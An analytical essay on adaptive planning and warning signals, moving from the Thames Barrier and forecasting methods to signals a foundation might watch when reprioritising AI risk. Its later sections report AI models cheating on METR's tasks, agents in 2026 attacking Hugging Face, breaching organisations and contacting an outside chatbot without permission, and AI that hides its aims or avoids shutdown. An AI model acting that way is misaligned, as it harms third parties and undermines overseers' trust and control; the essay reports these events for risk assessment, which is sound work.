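There are four options for the Barrier: improve it, add areas that can store floodwater, build a new one further downstream, or build one with locks that can close on every high tide. All four begin with maintaining the present defences and raising the downstream walls, so the agency doesn't have to choose yet. The limit of 50 closures exists because engineers need time between closures to maintain the gates and keep them reliable.

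The limit is an average because single years are misleading. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* counts 4 closures in the 1980s, 35 in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 88 from 2010 until about 2021, 50 of them in the stormy winter of 2013/14. If a single year at the limit had been the trigger, the agency would have had to rush to finish the upstream walls, even though closures then fell back to a few a year.

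The Environment Agency reviews the evidence every five years and updates the plan every ten. Its first ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), found that the sea at Southend had risen by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year since 1911 but 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990. Such evidence changes only the dates for building the new walls, not their heights.

*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* reports that the Environment Agency brought forward work on the upstream walls by 15 years, and the choice of a Barrier option from 2050 to 2040. The agency had originally favoured two options, upgrading the Barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. A new economic review found the costs and benefits of all the options much closer together, so the agency kept them all open. If it had committed to one of its favourites in 2012, it would have relied on figures that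 were replaced about ten years later.

Estimates of the Barrier's lifetime have risen and then fallen. When it opened in 1984, engineers expected it to last until 2030, and the agency later extended that to 2070. In August 2026, Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior agency officials now think it may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates are closing more often than expected. Rosanes adds in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that heavier use has worn the structure out faster. A plan fixed in 1984 would have scheduled the replacement decades too early, and one fixed in 2023 might schedule it too late.

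However, the timetable may not leave enough time to meet the new dates. The 2023 update allows 30 years between choosing an option in 2040 and having it in operation by 2070. With the same allowance, a barrier needed between 2050 and 2060 would have to be chosen between 2020 and 2030. The agency may be able to build faster than that, but a trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time for the response.

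According to the Russian news site 72news.ru, the same report said closures would reach 50 a year by 2035. If this second-hand account is right, the Barrier will reach the limit 15 years before the agency plans to finish the upstream walls.

The Environment Agency also partly controls the trigger. Raising the upstream walls would let it close the Barrier less often. It also plans to stop closing the Barrier for smaller river floods, which it expects to prolong the Barrier's life. Carbon Brief points out that improving one part of the system can delay the next threshold elsewhere. A fall in closures might therefore reflect a change in policy rather than a calmer sea. Anyone who uses a trigger for AI or biological risk will have the same problem if their actions affect what they are measuring.

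The plan has a good record on monitoring, since the agency has noticed changes and moved its deadlines, but it is unproven on construction because the agency has not yet had to choose or pay for a Barrier option. The Thames is also an easier case than AI because sea level rises by millimetres a year and the agency has more than a century of measurements at Southend. An AI system's abilities can change a great deal in the five years between the agency's reviews.

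### Long plans and short budgets

The hardest part of a plan that extends to 2100 is paying for it. In a report on the Thames plan's funding gap, the IET, a British engineering institution, put the cost of the whole plan at £16 billion. It gives the 2026 estimate for replacing the Barrier as at least £20 billion. The Environment Agency's *Better flood protection target exceeded* gives the government's planned investment in flood defences for all of England up to 2036 as at least £10.5 billion. A future government will have to spend about twice that on one river, largely to benefit people who will be voting long after it has left office.

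*Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process* (Popper, 2022) describes a similar problem in American security policy. Governments create foresight offices with great ceremony, then neglect them or abolish them in a reorganisation, because busy departments don't see how the offices help with their own work. The offices that survive have made other parts of the organisation want what they produce. Popper adds that plans tend not to change because the armed services negotiate for so long over an approved set of scenarios that nobody wants to reopen it, since a new scenario might threaten somebody's programme.

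Adaptive pathways reduce this problem by making the early steps cheap. For the Barrier, the agency scheduled a roadmap and a funding investigation by 2025, an options review by 2030 and a decision by 2040. One year's budget can cover a study, and fixed review dates mean nobody has to volunteer to reopen a settled plan. But low early costs also make it easy for each government to pay for the next study and leave construction to its successors.

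The foundation is in a better position than most governments because it can set money aside. It could commit $150 million of its $200 million to the split and keep $50 million for whichever field later needs it more, writing down in advance the condition for releasing the reserve. The reserve would do no good until it was spent, so the foundation should hold one only if it expects to learn something within the ten years that would change where the money goes.

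## Choosing which warning signs to watch

The foundation's $50 million reserve is useful only if the directors know what would make them release it. They are considering four possible futures, which combine fast or slow AI progress with strong or weak biological safeguards, but they can't wait ten years to see which one happens. They need earlier evidence and must agree in advance on how to interpret it.

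### Clusters of short-range questions

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, proposed breaking each scenario into a cluster of short-range questions and using forecasts on them to find out which scenario is emerging. They wanted to combine the two methods because a set of scenarios can cover too many futures to give guidance, while a forecast can answer a question too narrow to affect anyone's decision. Tetlock had suggested question clusters in a class published by Edge (2015), because forecasters need small questions with indisputable answers, whereas policymakers argue about big ones.

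One example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, called triumphant, ascendant, stagnant and imploding. To judge whether China was heading for the triumphant scenario, forecasters could estimate whether it would control the disputed island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its global television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers.

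Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. The question "Will checks on DNA orders be weak?" fails. "On 31 December 2028, will US federal law require companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check who their customers are?" comes much closer to passing.

Intelligence agencies have long used a similar method called indications and warnings. In the early 1960s, American officials listed actions that might precede a communist attack, such as large troop movements. Scoblic and Tetlock see two weaknesses in such lists: people who have imagined an attack are quick to see signs of one, and analysts are bad at recognising important events as they happen. A study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of the events they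 reported. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) gives the example of the gene-editing technique CRISPR, which journalists ignored when the original paper appeared in 2012.

Precise questions leave less room for people to see what they expect, and a varied cluster of questions prevents any one event from counting for too much. Forecasts can also give a warning before anything happens. If the estimated chance of China taking Itu Aba rose from 10% to 20%, the US Navy would want to know, even if China never took it.

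A cluster of questions gives stronger evidence when the questions are more independent of one another. Suppose the directors assign a 25% probability to the future with fast AI and weak safeguards, and then see three signals that are each three times as likely in that future as in the others. If the signals are independent within each future, they multiply the odds by 27 and raise the probability to 90%. If all three result from a single election, they count as roughly one signal and raise it only to 50%.

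Scoblic and Tetlock concede that even the best forecasters do little better than chance on events three to five years away, so the questions have to be short-range. But someone still has to judge how much an African television audience in the 2020s reveals about China in 2050, and a good record on short-range questions doesn't show that a forecaster can do that.

### Integrated strategic forecasting

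Researchers at RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus have developed this idea into a procedure called integrated strategic forecasting. It has five steps:

1. Agree on the topic, the period and the goals with the people who will use the results.
2. Write the scenarios and break them down into drivers, subdrivers and signals. Turn the signals into questions with clear answers, and keep the most informative ones.
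3. Arrange the questions on a map that connects each one to its signal and driver.
4. As the forecasts change, use the new probabilities and the forecasters' reasons to update the scenarios. If an answer contradicts an important assumption, reconsider the scenario itself.
5. Brief the decision-makers in time for their regular planning, then repeat the process.

For the foundation, biological safeguards would be a driver, checks on DNA orders would be a subdriver, and progress on a law requiring those checks would be a signal. If Congress passed the law but buyers moved to foreign sellers, the directors would have to rewrite their "strong safeguards" scenario, because they had assumed that a law would be enough.

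RAND illustrates the second step with a question about how to position NATO forces in Poland. Analysts first turn this into a question about how likely Russia is to invade Latvia, Estonia or Lithuania by 2027. They then ask forecasters smaller questions, such as how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends. To convert the answers into a probability of invasion, someone has to estimate how likely an invasion would be given each answer.

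The method is still exploratory. RAND ran its own forecasting platform from 2024 to 2026, with several thousand participants, and now helps clients use commercial ones. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend that American intelligence analysts use forecasting to supplement scenario planning rather than replace it.

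### Measuring the value of a question

Before deciding whether to watch for an event, the directors can ask how much they would expect to learn. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *c* the event. Their estimates have to satisfy

P(*U*) = P(*c*) × P(*U* | *c*) + P(not *c*) × P(*U* | not *c*).

In other words, the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the present one. Suppose the present estimate is 5%, the event has a 20% chance, and it would raise the estimate to 13%. Then

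5% = 0.2 × 13% + 0.8 × P(*U* | not *c*),

so if the event doesn't happen, the estimate must fall to 3%. A director who would go up to 13% after the event but stay at 5% without it is being inconsistent, because those answers average 6.6%. Either the present estimate should already be higher or the event is less alarming than the director claims. The same rule exposed the contradiction in the sceptic's forecasts about a cyberattack on the power grid.

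The value of information is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to change a belief or a decision. For beliefs, one common measure of the change from an old probability *p* to a new one *q* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

The value of the question is the average of this over the two answers:

P(*c*) × *D*(P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × *D*(P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*)).

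In the example, this is 0.2 × 0.0477 + 0.8 × 0.0049 = 0.0134. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.1985 on the same scale, so the question gives 6.8% of the maximum. Other events would be worth more or less to someone whose present estimate is 5%:

| Chance of the event | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
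| 20% | 13% | 3% | 6.8% |
| 1% | 13% | 4.9% | 0.24% |
| 1% | 50% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 5.2% | 3.2% | 0.21% |

An event that is very unlikely or almost certain is usually not worth watching for, unless the unlikely answer would change the estimate enormously.

The answer to a question can also change beliefs without changing any decision. Under the invented payoffs used to compare plans, the foundation should split its money when the probability of high AI risk is between about 23% and 50%, and spend everything on AI above that. Suppose that probability is 40%, and the answer to a question is equally likely to raise it to 49% or lower it to 31%. The foundation would split its money either way, so learning the answer has no value. If the probability starts at 48% and could move to 54% or 42%, the change is smaller, but one answer would make the foundation switch to spending everything on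 AI. Knowing the answer raises the expected payoff from 54.6 to 56.

### The conditional trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether interviews could produce more informative questions about AI risk than those already on popular forecasting sites. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the project from May 2022 to October 2023, first interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Thirteen of the experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%.

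Interviewees estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that would change their estimate, usually at three successive dates. They had to consider each event at least 10% likely. The result was a conditional tree, a simplified Bayesian network that branches according to whether each event happens. The institute offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

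Staff turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk of extinction below 1%, spent about a minute on each. Staff used these ratings, and those of colleagues standing in for worried experts, to choose a shortlist. The same eight superforecasters then gave more careful estimates, with about 20 minutes suggested for each question. In all, 13 of the 75 questions received this fuller rating, along with ten popular ones from Metaculus and another site, Manifold. The highest scores from each source, as a share of the maximum value, were:

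| Question | Source | Deadline | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes over a million deaths that nobody intended, and experts see no noticeable reduction in the risk afterwards | Interviews | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, elections, the internet, housing or jobs, or restrict their movement | Interviews | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years | Interviews | 2030 | 1.68% |
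| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | Interviews | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Experts consider pathogens that could threaten extinction feasible and fairly cheap to make | Interviews | 2030 | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | Forecasting sites | 2027 | 0.28% |
| An AI system passes a particular version of the Turing test | Forecasting sites | 2030 | 0.27% |

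For deadlines up to 2030, questions from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (*p* = 0.025). For later deadlines, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The comparison was biased towards the interview questions. People follow popular questions for many reasons, and nobody had chosen those questions for what they reveal about extinction. Most of the interview questions had also passed a filter based partly on quick ratings by the same eight people. As a check, staff randomly included two questions from the bottom half of the preliminary ratings. These scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the best popular questions. The interview questions' advantage may therefore come as much from rating questions and discarding the weak ones as from interviewing experts.

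With so few raters, one person could determine a question's rank. The second question in the table scored 3.55% mainly because of a superforecaster who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that person, the average would have been about 0.5%. The top question also ranked first because of one strong opinion. The raters agreed most about the pathogen question, and the question about power-seeking was the most robust when McCaslin and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant.

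Eleven worried experts, whose average probability of extinction was about 17%, also rated some of the questions. The question they found most informative was whether aligned AGI, meaning AGI that reliably does what people want, would exist by 2070. It scored 14.7% among them but 0.37% among the superforecasters, who preferred questions about concrete harm. A funder who watches only the signals one group finds informative may therefore never see evidence that would persuade the other.

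Seven superforecasters later considered every combination of answers to four leading questions. Their average estimate would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four events happened and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. But one person's estimate rose from 1% to 4.2% between the two surveys, perhaps because of recent events or thinking through the combinations. That was a larger increase than the average rater expected from seeing an AI system seek power.

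Nobody knows yet whether people will change their minds as much as they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking them again once the first questions resolve in 2030. The method also takes a lot of work, though AI forecasters might eventually reduce that work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but in a test about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional ones.

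The scores are also of limited use for ranking because they measure only what an event reveals about AI. The superforecasters expected the pathogen finding to nearly double their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. It would probably raise their estimate for engineered pandemics by more. If so, a funder might reasonably move money away from AI. To revise a ranking, the directors should ask how an event would change their estimates for both risks.

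### Turning a signal into a trigger

A signal is an observable development that bears on how large or how tractable a risk is. "Governments are losing interest in pandemics" might be one. To turn it into a trigger, the foundation has to add four things:

- A measurable level: ten named governments together spend less than $5 billion a year on pandemic preparedness.
- A date: the finance officer checks the published accounts every 30 June until 2035.
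- An owner: the head of the biology programme has to report the result to the board.
- A response: within 60 days of a figure below $5 billion, the board votes on moving $20 million from the reserve to pandemic protection.

The triggers in the Thames Estuary plan's adaptive pathways have the same parts. Requiring a vote by a fixed date stops the board from postponing the question forever and still lets it consider why spending fell. If spending fell because a vaccine had become much cheaper, for example, that would be a poor reason to spend more. Some critics will want the money to move automatically so that the board can't find an excuse to do nothing, but then it would move even in a case like this.

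The level should be close to the point where a different plan becomes best. If the directors put the probability of high AI risk at 40% and would move everything to AI if it rose above 50%, their odds have to rise from 2:3 to 1:1. That requires evidence at least one and a half times as likely if AI risk is high as if it isn't. Weaker evidence shouldn't change the plan on its own, though several weak signals together could.

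Before they see the evidence, people should set the level at which a warning sign triggers a response. *Limits of Prediction*, an article on the CIA's website, cites research by Barbara Mellers and Tetlock showing that people are often overconfident and seldom revise their predictions when they get new information. Once a figure is published, anyone who dislikes the response can argue that the figure doesn't count.

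The owner and the response matter because good forecasts can easily go unused. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* describes a model in which policymakers receive many forecasts but otherwise work as before. This is the least disruptive option, but it lets policymakers ignore every forecast. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* recommends including forecasts in regular intelligence briefings and having decision-makers actively review them. Scoblic and Tetlock also think the greatest obstacle is organisational, since daily business keeps officials' attention on the present.

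### How signals fail

A signal can be accurate and still arrive too late. Suppose the spending accounts appear six months after the year ends, the board takes two months to vote, and the biology programme needs two years to hire people and start work. The foundation needs a signal almost three years before the work has to start. The top question in the conditional trees study would be a very poor trigger for preventing a first disaster, because a million people would already be dead by the time it was answered.

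The worried experts' ratings suggest that this problem may be common. They expected questions about 2050 to 2070 to be about nine times as informative as those about 2030, so much of the evidence they wanted might come after the important decisions. Decision-makers can gain some time by acting on forecasts of a signal instead of waiting for the signal itself, but probably no more than the few years over which forecasters are reliable.

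Some signals are unlikely to appear even if the danger is real. China's economy last grew by more than 10% in 2010, and it grew by about 5% in 2023. A "no" to Scoblic and Tetlock's question about growth was therefore almost certain, and was very weak evidence about whether China would be triumphant in 2050. People may still treat such an answer as reassurance. In the table of invented events, the absence of an event with a 1% chance lowers the estimate only from 5% to 4.9%. Before relying on the absence of a signal, the directors should ask how often they would have seen it if the danger were real. An AI system that can hide its aims, for instance, might give no sign of seeking power until it could no longer be stopped.

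People may also manipulate a signal once money or reputation depends on it. A government could relabel ordinary hospital spending as pandemic preparedness. The head of the biology programme, who would gain from the $20 million, could choose a narrow definition that made spending look low. An enemy who learns that analysts watch for troop movements can hide them, or stage them to cause a false alarm.

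Precise wording doesn't fully prevent this, and it can show people exactly what they need to fake. Astral Codex Ten complains that people on prediction markets exploit the rules for deciding whether an event has happened. The foundation would do better to use several measures that are hard to manipulate at the same time, and to have someone with no stake in the money collect the data.

Signals that can be read in two ways are the hardest to use. On average, the superforecasters lowered their estimate of extinction risk if no aligned AGI existed by 2070, while the experts raised theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters may have taken this condition to mean that nobody had built AGI, but it could also mean that AGI existed and wasn't aligned. Asking separately whether AGI exists and, if so, whether it is aligned would remove the ambiguity.

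A minor disaster is an ambiguous warning sign because it both reveals danger and prompts people to protect themselves, and better wording can't entirely fix this. Suppose an accident would raise the estimated risk of catastrophe from 5% to 13% if nobody reacted, but new laws would then remove two thirds of that risk. The estimate would fall to about 4.3%, lower than before the accident. If the original 5% already allowed for that reaction, and the accident had a 20% chance of happening, its absence should raise the estimate slightly, to 5.2%.

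A question's wording can partly account for how people respond to a warning sign. The top question in the study counts the million deaths only if experts also find that the response did not noticeably reduce the risk. The expert who suggested the question about AI systems shutting people out had also specified an inadequate response, but the final version omitted this condition, so anyone who sees that event will have to judge the response separately.

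The reaction to an accident also affects priority. If governments spent billions on prevention, the foundation's next dollar might do less good than before, even if the risk had risen. But if they asked for safety standards that nobody had yet written, a small grant to write them might do far more. A trigger based on an accident should therefore require the board to check what others are now funding before it moves the reserve.

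## Signals for changing the priority of AI risk

The foundation's directors could use existing signals to decide when to change the priority of AI risk. Forecasters on both sides of the debate over AI risk have named events that would change their estimates, AI companies have published thresholds at which they promise to act, and independent testers publish measurements. By November 2026, several of these measurements had passed or come close to the named levels.

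### What would change each side's mind

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them work together for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a permanent dictatorship didn't count.

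The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to new attention to AI from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap between their estimates.

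The participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their estimates. The crux that would do most to bring the two sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

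Even resolving this crux would close very little of the gap. In the pair of participants that Rosenberg and colleagues use as typical, one put the risk at 22.9% and the other at 0.2%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. The concerned participant would go up to 30.5% after a "yes" and down to 19.4% after a "no", meaning that METR found nothing. The sceptic would stay at about 0.2% either way, so the gap would widen to about 30 points after a "yes" and narrow to about 19 after a "no". The pair's combined forecasts give a "yes" a 22% chance, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculate an expected gap of 21.48 points, about 5% smaller than before.

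A person's possible later estimates, weighted by their probability, must average out to the present one. A sceptic who puts AI risk at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise the estimate to 1%.

The median participants gave these answers about events by 2030, starting from estimates of about 25% and 0.1%:

| Event | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
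|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| AI autonomously creates and deploys new AI software | 10% | 30% | 2% | 0.21% |
| Two major powers declare war on each other for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |
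| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Experts agree on a solution, in principle, to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level | 12% | 10% | 5% | 0.05% |

As in the conditional trees study, the sceptics mostly looked for demonstrations of harm, or of the means to kill everyone. The concerned group looked for progress on alignment, which would have left the median sceptic's estimate unchanged. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. That is a poor trigger for a funder, because the funder would be waiting for other people to notice the evidence.

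Some answers also depended on how long people thought about the question. One event was a pair of accidents in which AI systems killed increasing numbers of people. In a forecast that took about ten minutes, the median concerned participant said the accidents would raise the risk to 37%. In a longer version of the exercise, the answer was 17%, below the starting estimate. This is probably because people with more time considered how governments would react.

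Neither group's median estimate would have changed in response to several much-discussed events, including American economic growth of 4% a year, AI systems writing successful apps and academic reviews, and a legal requirement to test AI models before release. Many participants thought 4% growth had too little to do with AI risk and wasn't unusual enough to be meaningful evidence.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters' estimates mostly reflect their prior beliefs, because little evidence could change anyone's mind about extinction from AI. The collaboration partly supports this, since participants changed their estimates little in eight weeks. But the median sceptic said they would raise their estimate tenfold if METR found the three abilities, so some evidence would matter to sceptics, though they don't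 expect to see it.

The two groups also disagreed much less about the long run. The concerned group put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Signals about the speed of AI progress are therefore more relevant to the disagreement than signals about whether powerful AI is possible. Signals about speed may also matter less for the priority of AI risk than for its estimated level. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

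### Task length

The best-known measure of speed is METR's "time horizon", here called task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. Testers time skilled professionals on more than a hundred software tasks, run an AI system several times on each and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the time the humans needed. Such a curve can be written as

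P(success) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*],

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the length at which the system succeeds half the time, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A task length of two hours doesn't mean that the system works for two hours, since it usually finishes much faster than a person would.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure of AI ability based on the length of the tasks AI can complete, counted as the time they take human experts. It reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. There is no widely accepted length at which AI risk should move up a list of priorities. METR, which published the paper, warns that reaching eight hours wouldn't mean that AI could do every job, because the tasks it uses are tidier than real work and have clear tests of success.

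Many people therefore watch the doubling time instead, but its estimate depends on which tasks are tested. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A funder who had planned to act if the estimate fell below 150 days would have had to act because of the revised tasks, even if AI progress had not changed.

A few months later, the best models reached the limit of the revised test. METR could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a task length of at least 16 hours. The Decoder points out that just five of the 228 tasks were that long. METR's next result was even harder to interpret, because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks. METR (2026) calculated its task length in three ways:

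| Treatment of cheating | Task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. A board that had promised to act at 40 hours could have used the table to justify either acting or waiting.

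On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. METR had added tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks of about one working week, and that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 3.6 months.

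If that continued, models would go from tasks that take a 40-hour week to tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year in about 20 months, since the increase is between five and six doublings. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take more than three years. The difference matters to a foundation that needs two years to hire staff and start a programme.

Models did much worse on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, a critic of extinction forecasts, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results. Models still have room to improve on these tests, but a score of zero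 can't show whether they are getting closer to useful work, so a funder would need partial marks to see a trend.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that task length badly overstates what AI can do. He uses data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that the tasks AI completes there are much shorter. At an 80% success rate, the task length inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. Data from real use include messy work, but they also partly measure employees' habits and trust, because employees choose which tasks to give an AI system. Neither measure is definitive, so a funder could require both to rise before acting.

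### The pace of AI research

Another proposed signal is AI speeding up its own development. If models do more of the research that produces their successors, AI could advance faster than efforts to make it safe. In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

METR, an outside reviewer, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, until 29 October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts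 for about 80% of the acceleration. That would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without AI assistance the scores would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before.

In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. METR gave these polls very little weight, but they are consistent with the lower figure. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

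A natural trigger is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. The 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy used a similar threshold, a year of progress equal to two years at the average rate from 2018 to 2024. Whether Anthropic has reached such a level depends on the method and the baseline. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, and warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster.

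Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave a funder relying on METR's judgement.

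In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi takes the result as a sign that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human help, though he calls this a naive extrapolation. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. The judgement tests suggest this is because choosing what to study is harder to automate than writing code.

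A doubled pace of progress would matter to the foundation even if it never led to full automation. A new programme takes two years to start, and in that time the field would advance as much as it previously did in nearly four. Any trigger the directors had set with the old rate in mind would come too late.

### Thresholds in developers' safety frameworks

AI companies have written their own triggers, often called if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it continues. OpenAI's framework sets "High" and "Critical" levels for abilities such as hacking. In February 2026 the company treated a model as High in hacking for the first time, as a precaution. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model and said it would limit the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The company set the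 level, announced that a model had reached it and responded, in the intended order.

Whether Anthropic's models have crossed its threshold for AI research is more disputed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. After reading her colleagues' assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration" in its policy. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

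The two METR judgements are compatible, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But they also show why a funder shouldn't wait for a company's announcement. The company defines the threshold, holds most of the evidence and bears the cost of the response, so it has reasons to decide slowly.

### Unauthorised actions

Sceptics in the collaboration wanted demonstrations rather than theories, and 2026 supplied several cases of AI agents attacking or contacting systems without permission. The companies' disclosures and press reports give these events:

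| Date | Event | What the company did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July 2026 | OpenAI agents in a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Paused part of its training for two weeks |
| Disclosed on 30 July 2026 | Anthropic models breached three organisations during tests | Halted outside hacking tests and paused some training for several weeks |
| 20 September 2026 | An OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission | Stopped the run, then paused training and tool use for its most capable models |

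METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined it. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. If so, the attack is strong evidence that AI agents can cause real damage while pursuing a narrow goal, but weaker evidence that they seek power for its own sake.

None of these events clearly meets the collaboration's strongest crux, which requires an evaluator to find that models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. One sceptic doubted that even this finding would mean much. He thought the abilities might be barely present and need not lead to harm, and he expected the finding to prompt people to work harder on safeguards. The pauses of 2026 fit that prediction, but they came after agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and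 OpenAI needed another pause within weeks of the first.

Incident counts are also a poor trigger because they rise with the number of agents and with companies' willingness to disclose incidents. A rate from a fixed test is better. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September that a version of GPT-6 Astra without its hacking safeguards carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The directors could track that rate across models if the institute kept the test the same.

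### Alignment results

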